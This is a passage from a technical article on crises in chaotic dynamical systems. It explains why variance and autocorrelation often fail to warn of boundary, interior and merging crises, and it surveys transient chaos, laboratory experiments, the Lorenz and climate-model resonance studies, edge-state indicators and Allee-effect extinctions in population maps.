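For s between √2 and 2 there are no periodic windows, and the attractor is a single chaotic interval from s(1 − s/2) to s/2. At s = 2 the attractor touches 0 and the boundary crisis occurs. All values between 0 and 1 are then equally likely, which gives a variance of 1/12 and an autocorrelation of 0. For smaller slopes the long-run distribution is a series of steps, and summing over them gives the other figures in this table.

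| Slope s | Distance from the attractor to 0 | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.180 | 0.039 | −0.46 |
| 1.9 | 0.095 | 0.056 | −0.30 |
| 1.99 | 0.010 | 0.079 | −0.06 |
| 1.999 | 0.001 | 0.083 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |

Both indicators rise, so a trend test on a record from s = 1.8 to s = 1.99 might well report a warning. But they rise because the attractor is spreading out, not because disturbances are decaying more slowly, which is what the test is meant to detect. Disturbances grow by the factor s at every step throughout. The rise also levels off. Moving ten times closer to the threshold, from 1.9 to 1.99, raises the variance by about 40%, and the next tenfold step raises it by only 5%. Before a saddle-node, each such step would multiply the variance by 3.2. Neither indicator shows that the attractor will vanish at a slope of s = 2.

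A rise is not typical of crises in general, either. Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra (2018), in *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow*, found that in the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, the decay of correlations gave no sign of an approaching boundary crisis.

### Survival after the threshold

Just above r = 4, the top of the logistic parabola rises above 1. Any x that satisfies r·x(1 − x) > 1 now leads out of the interval. Solving the equation r·x(1 − x) = 1 shows that these values form a gap around x = 1/2 with a width of

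√(1 − 4/r).

At r = 4.01 the gap is 0.050 wide. A path that lands on 1/2 continues to 1.0025, −0.010, −0.041, −0.17, −0.80 and −5.7, so it escapes within a few steps. Until a path enters the gap, it moves almost exactly as it would at r = 4.

The waiting time depends on how often the path comes near 1/2. At r = 4 the long-run density of x is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which equals 2/π, or 0.637, at x = 1/2. The chance of landing in a gap 0.050 wide is therefore about 0.637 × 0.050 = 0.032 at each step, and the mean survival time is 1/0.032, or about 31 steps. At r = 4.0001 the gap is 0.005 wide, so the chance is 0.0032 and the mean survival time is about 314 steps.

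For r close to 4, the width is approximately √(r − 4)/2, so the mean survival time τ is

τ ≈ π/√(r − 4).

The exponent of 1/2 comes from the rounded top of the parabola. When a rounded peak rises above a line by a small height h, the part above the line has a width proportional to √h. The tent map has a sharp peak, so the width of its gap, 1 − 2/s, is proportional to the excess slope, s − 2. Its mean survival time is s/(s − 2), so the exponent is 1, and at s = 2.01 the mean is 201 steps.

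Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1986) studied more generally how the average lifetime depends on the parameter p in boundary crises. Scholarpedia's *Crises* says that for a large class of systems the lifetime is proportional to |p − p_c|^(−γ), where p_c is the critical value of p and γ is the critical exponent. In some systems the lifetime grows much more steeply, as exp(κ/√|p − p_c|) with κ a constant. If κ = 1, the exponential is about 22,000 at a distance of 0.01 from p_c and about 10⁴³ at a distance of 0.0001. Such a system could be well past its crisis and still not leave the region of the former attractor within any period that matters to an observer.

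The motion between the crossing of the threshold and the escape is called transient chaos. Its length varies greatly from one run to the next, because a tiny change in the starting point alters the step at which the path hits the gap. The lengths follow an exponential distribution:

| r | Mean survival (steps) | One run in ten ends within | One run in ten lasts beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | 31 | 3 | 72 |
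| 4.0001 | 314 | 33 | 723 |
| 4.000001 | 3,142 | 331 | 7,234 |

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the expected time until escape does not depend on how long a path has already lasted. At r = 4.0001, it is 314 steps both for a path that has just started and for one that has lasted 1,000 steps. The path's variance stays close to 1/8 until the escape begins, so observing the path does not show how much time is left.

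The system can therefore cross the threshold without any visible change and collapse later, at a moment that depends on chance, whereas in the marble example the two events nearly coincide. If r rises by one millionth per step, adding up the chances of escape gives a 50% chance that the path has left within about 220 steps of r passing 4, when r is 4.00022. If r rises ten times more slowly, this median delay is about 470 steps. A forecaster who dated the threshold by the collapse would put it too late, and one who took normal behaviour as proof of safety would be wrong throughout the delay.

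The delay also leaves time to stop the path from escaping. As long as x lies between 0 and 1, bringing r back below 4 restores the attractor and the path stays on it, but this no longer works once x has dropped below 0.

### Sudden enlargement

The logistic map also has an interior crisis, at the end of its widest periodic window. Near r = 3.828, a saddle-node bifurcation creates two neighbouring cycles of three values, one stable and one unstable. As r rises, the stable cycle turns into chaos through repeated period-doubling, but the chaos is confined to three narrow bands that the path visits in a fixed order. At r = 3.8568 the bands run from 0.133 to 0.174, from 0.445 to 0.555 and from 0.953 to 0.964. One end of each band has just reached the unstable cycle, whose values are 0.174, 0.555 and 0.953.

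Above this value of r, the path can slip past the unstable cycle, and the attractor covers everything from 0.133 to 0.964, about five times the combined width of the three bands. Just past the crisis, slips are rare, so the path rotates among the three bands as before for a long time, wanders through the whole range for a while, and then returns to the rotation.

Scholarpedia illustrates the same sequence with a model of light pulses in an optical cavity. The crisis occurs when a parameter reaches about 7.269. At 7.26, one variable stays roughly between −0.25 and 0.65. At 7.33, it behaves much the same except for bursts outside this range, which begin near steps 210, 300 and 750 of the published run. The waiting times between bursts are again exponentially distributed, and they shorten as the parameter moves further past the crisis.

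Some interior crises are difficult to recognise in a time series, even after they occur. *Chaotic saddles and interior crises in a dissipative nontwist system* (2022) examines a map with two interior crises. In one, the attractor collides with a chaotic unstable set that extends over a wide region, and clear bursts follow. After the other, more local collision, the system also alternates between two kinds of motion, but they are hard to tell apart in a time series.

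The system's largest excursion may be the most useful quantity to track before an interior crisis. In *Early warning signal for interior crises in excitable systems*, Karnatak, Kantz and Bialonski (2017) simulated a pair of coupled model neurons and a simplified climate model. In both, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation stayed roughly constant up to the crisis, but the maximum grew at an increasing rate, roughly proportional to one over the remaining distance to the threshold. Measuring the maximum takes a lot of data, however. The neuron study used 20 runs of 100,000 time units at each value of the coupling between the neurons, and real records rarely contain that much.

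### Two attractors that become one

A merging crisis needs a symmetry. A simple map that has one is

x becomes a·x(1 − x²),

which treats positive and negative values alike. As long as its largest value on the positive side, 0.385a, is below 1, a path that starts between 0 and 1 remains positive for ever. A mirror-image attractor lies on the negative side. At a = 2.598 the peak reaches 1, the rule sends 1 to 0, and both attractors touch the unstable state at 0 that separates them. Above this value, a positive path occasionally lands beyond 1, becomes negative at the next step and stays negative until the same accident happens on the other side.

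A record taken before the crisis covers only one of the two regions and shows no sign of the other. If the average is M in one region and −M in the other, the variance of a long record increases by about M² after the crisis. A short record may well miss this increase because it can fall entirely within one spell in a single region.

The physical counterpart is a particle moving with friction in a landscape of two equal valleys while a periodic force shakes it. Under weak shaking, the particle moves chaotically within one valley, but stronger shaking makes it switch between the two at irregular intervals. *A unified model for the dynamics of driven ribbon* (2013) finds such a crisis in equations for a magnetic ribbon in an oscillating field. The attractor suddenly spreads over both valleys when the field strength reaches 11.194 in the model's units. Above this threshold, the average stay in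 the old region shrinks as a power of the distance from it, with an exponent of about 1.06.

### Crises in the laboratory

Experimenters began to look for crises soon after the theory appeared. *Direct observation of crises of the chaotic attractor in a nonlinear oscillator* reports three interior crises in a driven oscillator, observed in real time, and attributes each sudden change to the attractor's intersection with an unstable orbit. Later experiments also measured how long the system stays in its old region, a sharper test of the theory.

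Ushakov, Korneyev and colleagues (2007), in *Excitability of chaotic transients in a semiconductor laser*, studied a boundary crisis in a laser that receives part of its own light back. As they raised the current in the section that controls the timing of this feedback, the light output began to oscillate, acquired a second frequency and became chaotic. At 6.85 milliamperes the spectrum was still that of fully developed chaos, but at 6.87 the chaos stopped abruptly and the laser shone steadily.

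Just beyond the threshold, the laser emits steady light, so there are no chaotic lifetimes to measure. The team therefore pushed the laser back into the region the lost attractor had occupied by firing light pulses 30 trillionths of a second long into it. Weak pulses had little effect, and the laser returned to steady light within about two billionths of a second. Pulses above a sharp threshold strength set off irregular spikes whose spectrum was practically identical to that of the old chaos. The team repeated the measurement many times to obtain the probability that the laser was still chaotic at each moment after the pulse.

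This probability fell as a single exponential at all three plotted distances from the crisis (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 milliamperes). The mean lifetime was inversely proportional to the distance, so the exponent γ was close to 1. Beyond about 0.1 milliamperes, the lifetime levelled off at 1.8 billionths of a second. Close to the crisis, some episodes lasted more than 100 times that long.

The experiment confirms the survival law in a system far more complicated than the logistic map, with an attractor whose dimension the team calculated to be about 3.5. It also counts against a suggestion that the exponent should rise with the dimension of the chaos. One-dimensional maps generically have γ = 0.5 and a three-dimensional example had given 1.5, so a value near 1 is lower than that suggestion implied. However, the experimenters measured the lifetimes by kicking a laser at rest. They did not let the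 current drift through the threshold and record how long the original chaos lasted afterwards.

Becker, Rödelsperger and colleagues (1998), in *Intermittency in spin-wave instabilities*, found much larger exponents at an interior crisis. They placed a polished sphere of a magnetic crystal, 0.71 millimetres across, in a steady magnetic field and drove its magnetisation with microwaves. For some settings, the transmitted signal showed weak chaos with bursts of large oscillations. The bursts all began in a similar way, as expected if the path always leaves the old attractor near the same unstable cycle. The team then varied the magnetic field and measured the mean time between bursts at three levels of microwave power, which gave exponents of 2.2, 2.5 and 2.6. The length of the bursts, measured at the middle power, hardly depended on the field.

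Theory relates these exponents to the motion near the unstable cycle. For this kind of crisis in two dimensions,

γ = 0.5/(1 − T_in/T_out),

where T_in is the time scale on which paths approach the cycle along its attracting direction, and T_out is the time scale on which they leave it along the repelling one. If the approach is almost instantaneous, γ is 0.5, as in the logistic map. An exponent of 2.5 requires T_in to be 80% of T_out. Becker and colleagues could not measure T_in, because the bursts contained too few clean oscillations. They therefore fixed one constant from the middle exponent and predicted the other two, obtaining 1.4 and 2.7. The second prediction is close to the measured 2.6, but the first is well below 2.2, so the check supports little more than the direction of the trend.

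The exponent γ strongly affects how accurately a crisis can be located from data. Moving ten times closer to the threshold lengthens the mean wait for a burst by a factor of 3.2 if γ is 0.5, and by a factor of 316 if γ is 2.5. With γ at 2.5, a record of ordinary length would contain no bursts over a wide range beyond the crisis, so the observer would place the threshold too late. *Determination of Crisis Parameter Values by Direct Observation of Manifold Tangencies* describes a method that avoids long waits. At the crisis, the set of paths that lead away from one unstable cycle just touches the set of paths that lead into the same cycle or a related one. The method looks for this contact, which takes much less data than fitting the lifetimes, and it worked in an experiment as well as in simulations.

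Noise makes the threshold itself less distinct. In the logistic map at r = 3.99, the top of the attractor is only 0.0025 below the edge of the basin, so a random push of that size can send the path out before the crisis. Sommerer, Ditto and colleagues (1991), in *Experimental confirmation of the scaling theory for noise-induced crises*, measured the effect on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a strip of material whose stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. They drove the ribbon periodically into chaos. With little noise, bursts appeared only when the driving frequency f was below a critical value f_c, and the team determined γ from the mean time between them. They then set the frequency at or above f_c, where bursts should not occur without noise, and added noise of strength σ. The mean time τ between bursts followed the predicted law,

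τ ≈ σ^(−γ)·g((f − f_c)/σ),

in which g is a function of the distance to the crisis divided by the noise strength. At f = f_c the function has a fixed value, so halving the noise multiplies the waiting time by 2^γ, with the same γ as in the nearly noise-free ribbon.

The shift can be large compared with the range over which a crisis develops. In the neuron model of Karnatak and colleagues, bursts begin at a coupling strength of about 0.1280 without noise. Adding noise of strength 0.0001 to one of the equations lowers this threshold to about 0.1186.

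## Why a record from a chaotic system may not show an approaching crisis

As a boundary crisis approaches, states close to the attractor take longer and longer to return to it. In that sense a chaotic attractor loses stability before the crisis, just as a resting state does before a saddle-node bifurcation. But a system that is already on its attractor never has to return to it, so its record need not contain information about the return time.

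### Following a cloud of states

Nobody can predict a single chaotic path for long, but the way many paths spread out is predictable. If a million copies of one system start from slightly different states, each copy moves irregularly, but the fraction of copies in each region changes in an orderly way and usually settles to a fixed value.

To follow such a cloud on a computer, researchers divide the space of states into boxes and count what fraction of the copies in each box moves to every other box in a fixed time. They use the resulting table to estimate how the cloud will be spread after that time. Mathematicians call the exact rule, without boxes, a transfer operator.

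A model with three boxes is enough to show how this works. Boxes A and B make up the attractor, and box C is a region just outside it but still in its basin. At each step, 60% of the copies in A or B stay in their box and 40% move to the other. Of the copies in C, a fraction q stays, and the rest move in equal numbers to A and B.

An even split between A and B, with nothing in C, never changes. If A holds more copies than B, the imbalance shrinks to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its size at each step. An excess of copies in C shrinks to a fraction q of its size at each step. Every cloud is a mixture of these three patterns, so the factors 1, 0.2 and q describe how it changes.

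A resonance is such a factor expressed as a rate, which is the natural logarithm of the factor divided by the length of a step. The resonance is 0 for the unchanging pattern and −1.61 per step for the imbalance between A and B. For the excess in C, it is −0.69 per step if q is 0.5 and −0.01 per step if q is 0.99. If a pattern oscillates as it fades, its resonance is a complex number whose real part is the rate of fading. For the marble in the tray, the nonzero resonance closest to zero is −k, where k is the local decay rate.

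Stable resonances describe how a cloud approaches the attractor, as the factor q does here. Unstable resonances describe how the cloud mixes on the attractor, as the factor 0.2 does. "Unstable" refers to the directions in which nearby chaotic paths separate, although the pattern itself still dies away.

Hastings and colleagues give the link to autocorrelation for systems with random noise. Scaled so that it starts at 1, the autocorrelation of any measured variable at a time lag t is approximately

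w₁·exp(λ₁t) + w₂·exp(λ₂t) + …

where the λ are the resonances other than zero. Every variable has the same λ. The weights w depend on the variable, and a pattern has a large weight if its presence clearly changes the variable's average over the cloud. Near a tipping point the spectral gap, the distance between zero and the next resonance, shrinks to nothing. One of the exponentials then decays very slowly, but an observer sees this only if its weight is large enough.

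In the three-box system without noise, the autocorrelation of a variable that is +1 in A and −1 in B depends only on the factor 0.2, so it is 0.2 at lag one and 0.04 at lag two. The factor q does not contribute to the autocorrelation of this or any other variable, because a system that moves between A and B never enters C. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average return from C takes 100 steps instead of 2, but the record does not change.

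### The Lorenz equations

Tantet and colleagues looked for the same separation in a real chaotic system, the Lorenz equations for convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

They set σ to 10 and β to 8/3 and varied ρ, which represents the strength of the heating. For ρ between about 13.93 and 24.06, chaos is temporary, and paths end at one of two resting states. Above 24.06 there is a chaotic attractor, but the two resting states remain stable until ρ reaches 24.74, and an unstable cycle runs around each. These cycles are the edge states, the unstable sets on the boundaries between the basins. When ρ falls from Lorenz's original value of 28 to 24.06, the chaotic attractor touches the cycles and a boundary crisis destroys it.

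The team divided a ball that contains all the long-run motion into 32 million boxes. They obtained both families of resonances by starting 6.4 billion short runs spread evenly through the ball, about 200 per box, and recording which box each had reached 0.05 time units later. Most of these runs began away from the attractor. They obtained the unstable resonances alone by counting the same box-to-box moves in 24 long runs of 100,000 time units each, all already settled on the attractor. An observer with an ordinary record has only this second kind of data.

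In the short runs, a resonance approached zero as ρ neared 24.06 and moved away on the other side. In the long runs, the gap between zero and the nearest resonance did not change significantly between ρ = 28 and the crisis. The autocorrelation of z, calculated directly from the record, kept decaying at about the same rate, and the team report the same for other pairs of variables. The resonance that signals the crisis was a stable one and contributed nothing to the record.

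The evidence for the slow resonance is weaker than the evidence for the flat autocorrelation of z, which does not depend on the boxes. Between 24.06 and 24.74 the system has three attractors, so the calculation should have given three resonances of exactly zero, but it gave only one. Although the boxes are small, they blur positions slightly, which lets the computed cloud leak between basins that are separate in the equations. On the chaotic side of the crisis, the slow resonance therefore partly measures this leakage.

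Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences between neighbouring paths grow or shrink, also gave no warning of the crisis. In the Lorenz equations, the three exponents always add up to −(1 + σ + β), or about −13.7, and one of them is zero. The largest must stay positive throughout because the chaotic set exists on both sides of the crisis, at a parameter value of 24.06, although it attracts nearby paths on only one side. The computed exponents varied only slightly near the crisis.

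Covariant Lyapunov vectors give the directions of this growth and shrinkage, and other researchers had conjectured that these directions line up before certain crises. But two of them can be almost parallel at any value of ρ near the unstable resting state at the origin, which is part of the Lorenz attractor, so their alignment doesn't indicate how close ρ is to 24.06. Both measures are calculated from small differences along paths on the attractor, while the approaching cycles lie outside it.

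### Lingering near the unstable set

Thompson and Sieber list one precursor for crises, which is that the system lingers near the unstable set it is about to touch. This is reasonable because motion near such a set is often slow. The tent map shows how large the effect can be. Its attractor touches the unstable state 0 when the map's slope s reaches 2.

From the lowest point of the attractor, the path takes 2 steps to climb above 0.25 at s = 1.9, 5 steps at s = 1.99 and 8 steps at s = 1.999. Each time the distance to the crisis shrinks tenfold, the longest visit near 0 grows by about three steps. These long visits also become rarer. The path comes within twice the attractor's minimum distance from 0 about once in 200 steps at s = 1.99 and once in 2,000 at s = 1.999. The share of time it spends below 0.01 rises from almost zero at s = 1.99 to 0.7% at s = 1.999, and levels off at 1% at the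 crisis.

A chaotic trajectory lingers when it passes close to a saddle, but this lingering does not grow without limit as a crisis approaches, unlike the recovery time before a saddle-node bifurcation. The trajectory also passes close to the saddle only occasionally, whereas a periodic orbit approaching a saddle does so on every cycle.

In the Lorenz equations, correlations did not decay more slowly near the crisis at ρ ≈ 24.06, although this should be a favourable case for seeing such a slowdown. The unstable cycles repel only weakly when ρ is close to 24.74, as it is at the crisis, so a trajectory that lands near one should stay there for a while.

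A better quantity to track is the shortest distance between the path and the unstable set. In the tent map, this distance falls almost linearly to zero. Tantet and colleagues calculated it for the Lorenz equations and found that it shrinks almost to zero at the crisis. But to use it, an observer must know where the unstable set is, which normally requires a good model.

### A climate model in which correlations do slow

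A warning can nevertheless appear in an undisturbed record. In *Crisis of the Chaotic Attractor of a Climate Model* (2015), Tantet, Lucarini and colleagues studied PlaSim, a simplified global climate model with a turbulent atmosphere, sea ice and a 50-metre layer of ocean without currents. The atmosphere alone has about 10,000 variables. When solar input is between about 1,265 and 1,433 watts per square metre, the model has two chaotic attractors: a warm climate like today's and an ice-covered "snowball" whose average surface temperature is 40 to 50 degrees lower. The warm attractor disappears if solar input drops below about 1,265 watts per square metre.

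The team ran the model for 10,000 years at each of ten fixed values of solar input between 1,265 and 1,360. They took yearly averages of the fraction of the northern hemisphere covered by sea ice and the surface temperature near the equator. They divided the range of each quantity into boxes and estimated the resonances from the yearly moves between boxes. The relaxation time in the table is one over the decay rate of the slowest pattern, estimated from sea ice alone. The last column shows the lag-1 autocorrelation, calculated from the relaxation time, that yearly data would have if only this pattern contributed.

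| Solar input (W/m²) | Relaxation time (years) | Implied lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 1,300 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 1,290 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| 1,280 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 1,275 | 5.7 | 0.84 |
| 1,270 | 7.7 | 0.88 |
| 1,265 | 16.4 | 0.94 |

With both quantities together, the relaxation time rose from about 2 years to more than 17. The variance of each also increased sharply below 1,300, and the distributions became lopsided, with occasional large advances of the ice.

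The signal comes late, because the relaxation time hardly changes between 1,360 and 1,290, almost three quarters of the way to the crisis. Measuring it also takes a long record. The estimates held up when the team used only a quarter of each run, but that is still more than 2,400 years of steady climate. A 150-year record would contain only about nine relaxation times at the last value in the table.

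Tantet and colleagues attribute the difference from the Lorenz equations to the mechanism that destroys the warm climate. When the surface cools, more ice forms, the ice reflects more sunlight, and the surface cools further. Heat carried from the tropics normally stops this feedback, but less effectively as the sun weakens. Ordinary weather can start the feedback, so the warm climate makes many small excursions toward the snowball state while still on its attractor, and its record shows how long they take to die away.

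They also offer a more mathematical version of this explanation. The atmosphere changes much faster than the ice and ocean, so it acts on them like random noise and keeps pushing them away from the state in which they would otherwise settle. The stable resonances of the ice and ocean then influence the record of the whole model. Consistent with this, the results hardly changed when the team counted moves over three or five years instead of one.

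Neither explanation is proven, and the team describe their general claim as a reason for further study. Two averaged quantities give only a very reduced picture of the model, so slowing in them does not establish that the full model's unstable resonances approach zero, and some other quantities did not slow. The evidence that the warm attractor collides with an edge state comes from a simpler, related model. In their later paper on the Lorenz equations, Tantet and colleagues say the PlaSim results are not conclusive enough, partly because they could not follow the statistics right up to the crisis.

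PlaSim also produced a false alarm. At some values of solar input not shown in the table, correlations decayed even more slowly than at values closer to the crisis. The model represents sea ice in whole grid boxes, and at those values the ice edge occasionally switched between two neighbouring rows. An analyst who looked only at the autocorrelation could have mistaken this artefact for a sign of an approaching collapse.

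### What noise or a push reveals

If the missing information lies off the attractor, an experimenter can obtain it by pushing the system there. In the three-box example, this means placing many copies in C and counting how many remain after five steps, which is 3% for q = 0.5 and 95% for q = 0.99. Tantet and colleagues suggest that such recovery tests may work where correlations fail, provided that the push has a component across the attractor. A push along the attractor only moves the system to a state it would have visited anyway.

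A recovery test is harder in a chaotic system than in one at rest. Small differences grow, so after a push the system never rejoins the path it would otherwise have followed. Only the distribution of possible states recovers, so the experimenter has to repeat the push many times and compare the spread of outcomes with the undisturbed spread. The push must also be smaller than the distance from the attractor to the edge of its basin, which shrinks to zero at the crisis. A larger push may cause the transition that the test is meant to anticipate.

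Random noise pushes the system without anyone having to intervene. Suppose that at each step the noise has a one in a thousand chance of knocking a system in A or B into C. The table compares three variables that an observer might record.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in C | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| Autocorrelation of a variable that is +1 in A, −1 in B, 0 in C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Autocorrelation of a variable that is +1 in A, −1 in B, +1 in C | 0.20 | 0.27 |
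| Autocorrelation of a variable that is 0 in A, 0 in B, 1 in C | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The record now includes the slow return from C, but how strongly it shows depends on which variable the observer measures. A variable that equals 0 in C still gives no warning, and its variance even falls, from 0.998 to 0.909. The variable that equals +1 in both A and C gives a weak warning. Its autocorrelation at lag ten is 0.07 instead of practically zero, which is a clearer sign than the small rise at lag one. Only the variable that separates C from the attractor shows the full slowing.

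This works only if the noise acts on the system itself, because measurement errors do not push the system off the attractor. Tantet and colleagues add the mathematical condition that the system's own motion must be able to spread the noise into every direction. The two families of resonances are then no longer distinct, and correlations decay at the same rates at which the system recovers. If the noise is weak, the important term may still have too little weight to measure, even when this condition is met.

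### Choosing a variable with the help of the edge state

Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, propose calculating the edge state first to find a variable that separates the attractor from the dangerous region outside it. Weak noise rarely drives a system far from its attractor, but when it does, the system tends to follow one most likely route, which leads to the edge state. Excursions along this route become longer and more frequent as the threshold approaches. A variable that differs strongly between the attractor and the edge state should show these excursions.

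They tested the idea on a noisy version of Stommel's two-box model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north at the surface and cold water south at depth. In suitable units, the strength of the model's circulation is the temperature contrast minus the salinity contrast. The variance of this strength hardly changed as the model approached the threshold. But the variance of the sum of the two contrasts rose almost as much as that of the combination with the largest rise, because the edge state lies nearly in the direction of the sum.

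In a five-box model, the circulation collapses when the extra freshwater input reaches about 0.321 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second). As the input rose from 0.2 to 0.315 sverdrups, the variance of the salinity rose about tenfold in the North Atlantic and tropical boxes but stayed practically the same in the Southern Ocean and Indo-Pacific boxes. The variance of a combination of the North Atlantic and tropical salinities that points from the normal state to the edge state rose almost twentyfold.

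Both box models have resting states and ordinary saddle-nodes, so they show only that the right variable can uncover a hidden signal. The third test used Veros, a global ocean model with chaotic attractors. Researchers had already found its edge state by edge tracking, which follows a pair of runs on either side of the basin boundary and repeatedly brings them back together. Lohmann and colleagues compared 83 quantities in this edge state with their averages under a strong and a collapsed circulation. Most edge-state values fell between the two averages, except that the deep Atlantic was colder and less salty than under either circulation.

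They tested the resulting prediction by adding random monthly changes to the surface temperature and salinity that drive the model. They compared long runs at a freshwater input of about 0.296 sverdrups with runs at 0.356, close to the collapse. The standard deviations of temperature and salinity in the deep northern and tropical Atlantic at least doubled, while most other quantities changed little. The maximum strength of the circulation, the most obvious quantity to monitor, became slightly less variable, and this decrease in variability was the largest among all 83 quantities.

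The result is encouraging because the calculation singled out the deep Atlantic before the team compared variability. But it comes from one collapse in one model, and the team could not say how strong realistic noise would be. The model also has several neighbouring attractors with a strong circulation, and some of the extra variability may come from noise that moves the system among them. That would not easily explain why the deep Atlantic stands out, since those attractors differ in many other quantities. Lohmann and colleagues also say that a position beyond both attractors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong signal.

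The method also requires a model that contains the alternative state, as do two related proposals for systems without chaos. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, use an edge state to locate the threshold when conditions change too fast for slowing to develop. Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, calculate the width of the zone between two basins in which noise determines the outcome.

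### Growth of the attractor

Growth of the attractor can warn of some interior crises, even without noise. Karnatak and colleagues called this effect critical attractor growth and used it to predict where the crisis would occur. They found it in two models of excitable systems, in which a small push beyond a threshold sets off a large excursion.

The method uses the rate at which the largest excursion grows as the parameter changes. This rate is roughly proportional to one over the distance to the crisis, so a log-log plot of the rate against the distance is a straight line with a slope of about −1. The analyst does not know the distance, but can guess a critical parameter value and draw the plot. The line bends one way if the guess is too close and the other way if it is too far. The guess that gives the straightest line is the forecast. The straightest lines had slopes of −0.98 in the neuron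 model and −1.19 in the climate model.

The forecasts were accurate only when they used data from very close to the crisis. With 50 settings of the coupling between the neurons, the method located the crisis well if the nearest setting was within about 0.0001 of the critical value, 0.12799. In the climate model, the nearest setting had to be within about 0.0000035 of the critical value, 3.35418. From further away, the method placed the crisis too early, which is safer than placing it too late.

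The pattern persisted in the neuron model with noise, but the slope changed to −0.77 and the threshold shifted by more than 90 times the range within which the noise-free forecasts were accurate. This test used 5,000 simulated runs of 400 million time units at each setting. An observer of a real system would also need to know the parameter precisely and wait at each value for the rarest large excursion.

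There is no general proof that an attractor's growth accelerates before a crisis, and the logistic map is a counterexample. Its largest value, r/4, rises at a constant rate as r passes the interior crisis at 3.8568, because the attractor expands into the gaps between its three bands and not beyond the highest one. Karnatak and colleagues suspect that the accelerating growth comes from the geometry of excitable systems, in which a narrow channel leads from the ordinary motion to the large excursions. As the crisis approaches, the trajectory gets further into regions it could not reach before.

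## Discrete-time and population models that collapse while variance stays flat or falls

A population counted once a year can overshoot its long-run level. After a good year, too many animals compete for the same food, and the next count drops below that level instead of easing back towards it. The marble in the tray cannot do this because it stops at the bottom of the dent. Overshooting can make autocorrelation fall instead of rise before a bifurcation, and it can carry a population in a single step across a threshold that a marble could only cross gradually.

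### Autocorrelation near a period-doubling

The Ricker map, which the fisheries biologist William Ricker published in 1954, is a standard model of overshooting:

x becomes x·exp(r(1 − x))

Here x is the population density as a fraction of the carrying capacity, the density that the environment can support, and r is the growth rate. Each generation multiplies a small deviation from the resting state, x = 1, by the factor c = 1 − r. If r lies between 1 and 2, c is negative, so a generation above the resting state tends to precede one below it. At r = 2, c reaches −1 and the resting state loses its stability in a period-doubling. Beyond that point, the population alternates between a high and a low density.

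With independent noise of variance θ² at each step, the variance is again θ²/(1 − c²) and the lag-1 autocorrelation is c. The last row of the table gives the variance that remains after averaging the counts in pairs of years.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation, c | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| Variance (in units of θ²) | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
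| Lag-2 autocorrelation, c² | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Variance of two-year averages (in units of θ²) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Recovery slows sharply as r rises from 1.5 to 1.95. After one step, a deviation keeps half its size at r = 1.5 and 95% at r = 1.95. The variance rises almost eightfold, but the autocorrelation falls from −0.5 to −0.95, so an alarm set for rising autocorrelation would not go off. The usual conversion of autocorrelation c to a decay rate, k = −ln(c)/Δt, also fails, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

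Using the absolute value of c solves the problem and gives decay rates of 0.69 and 0.05 per step. Comparing each count with the one two years earlier also works, because the lag-2 autocorrelation rises from 0.25 to 0.90. Averaging the counts in pairs cancels high years against low ones, so the variance of the averages falls all the way to the bifurcation. Smoothing a record before analysis can therefore remove its only warning signal.

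### A population that jumps over its own threshold

Many populations need a minimum density to grow, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. It can arise because animals fail to find mates or because predators take a larger share of a small population. *Allee effects, extinctions, and chaotic transients in simple population models* (Schreiber, 2003) cites a field study of English oaks in which insects destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops but as little as 30% in large ones.

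Schreiber added predators of this kind to the Ricker map:

x becomes x·exp(r(1 − x) − m/(1 + sKx))

The new term is the loss to predators, and its strength is set by m, the predation intensity. The denominator makes the loss per prey animal smaller when prey are common, because each predator needs time to handle what it catches. K is the carrying capacity and s is proportional to the handling time. They affect the model only through their product.

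If m is greater than r but not too large, and sK is greater than 1, the map has two positive equilibria. The lower one is the Allee threshold, A, below which the population dies out. In a one-variable continuous-time model, a population above A stays above it as long as conditions are constant. In a model with yearly steps, it can fall below A in one generation, and the risk is greatest just after the highest peak.

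Whether the population survives therefore depends on the highest density the map can produce and the size of the crash that follows. The values below are for r = 4.5 and sK = 16, one of Schreiber's main examples.

| Predation m | Highest density | Density one generation later | Allee threshold A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
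| 10 | 1.58 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

At m = 12 the worst crash still ends above the threshold, but at m = 10 it ends below, and almost every starting density eventually leads to extinction. The change is a boundary crisis at m ≈ 10.29, where the lowest point of the chaotic attractor touches A. A fall in predation causes the extinction because prey that suffer fewer losses to predators reach higher peaks and then crash harder.

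Schreiber found that enrichment can have the same effect. At m = 8, as sK rises, the population goes from a steady density through repeated period-doublings to chaos and extinction. In a second model, where the Allee effect comes from difficulty finding mates, fast-growing species are more at risk if they find mates easily. The proof that almost every starting density leads to extinction requires a technical condition on the shape of the map. Schreiber proved that the mating model meets this condition but relied partly on numerical checks for the predation model.

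The old chaos can continue for a while, as after any boundary crisis. At m = 10 the time to extinction averages 14.86 generations with a standard deviation of 13.83, which is close to an exponential distribution, where the mean and standard deviation are equal. Schreiber warns that in other cases a population could be past the threshold for hundreds of generations before anyone noticed.

### Three thresholds and two directions for variance

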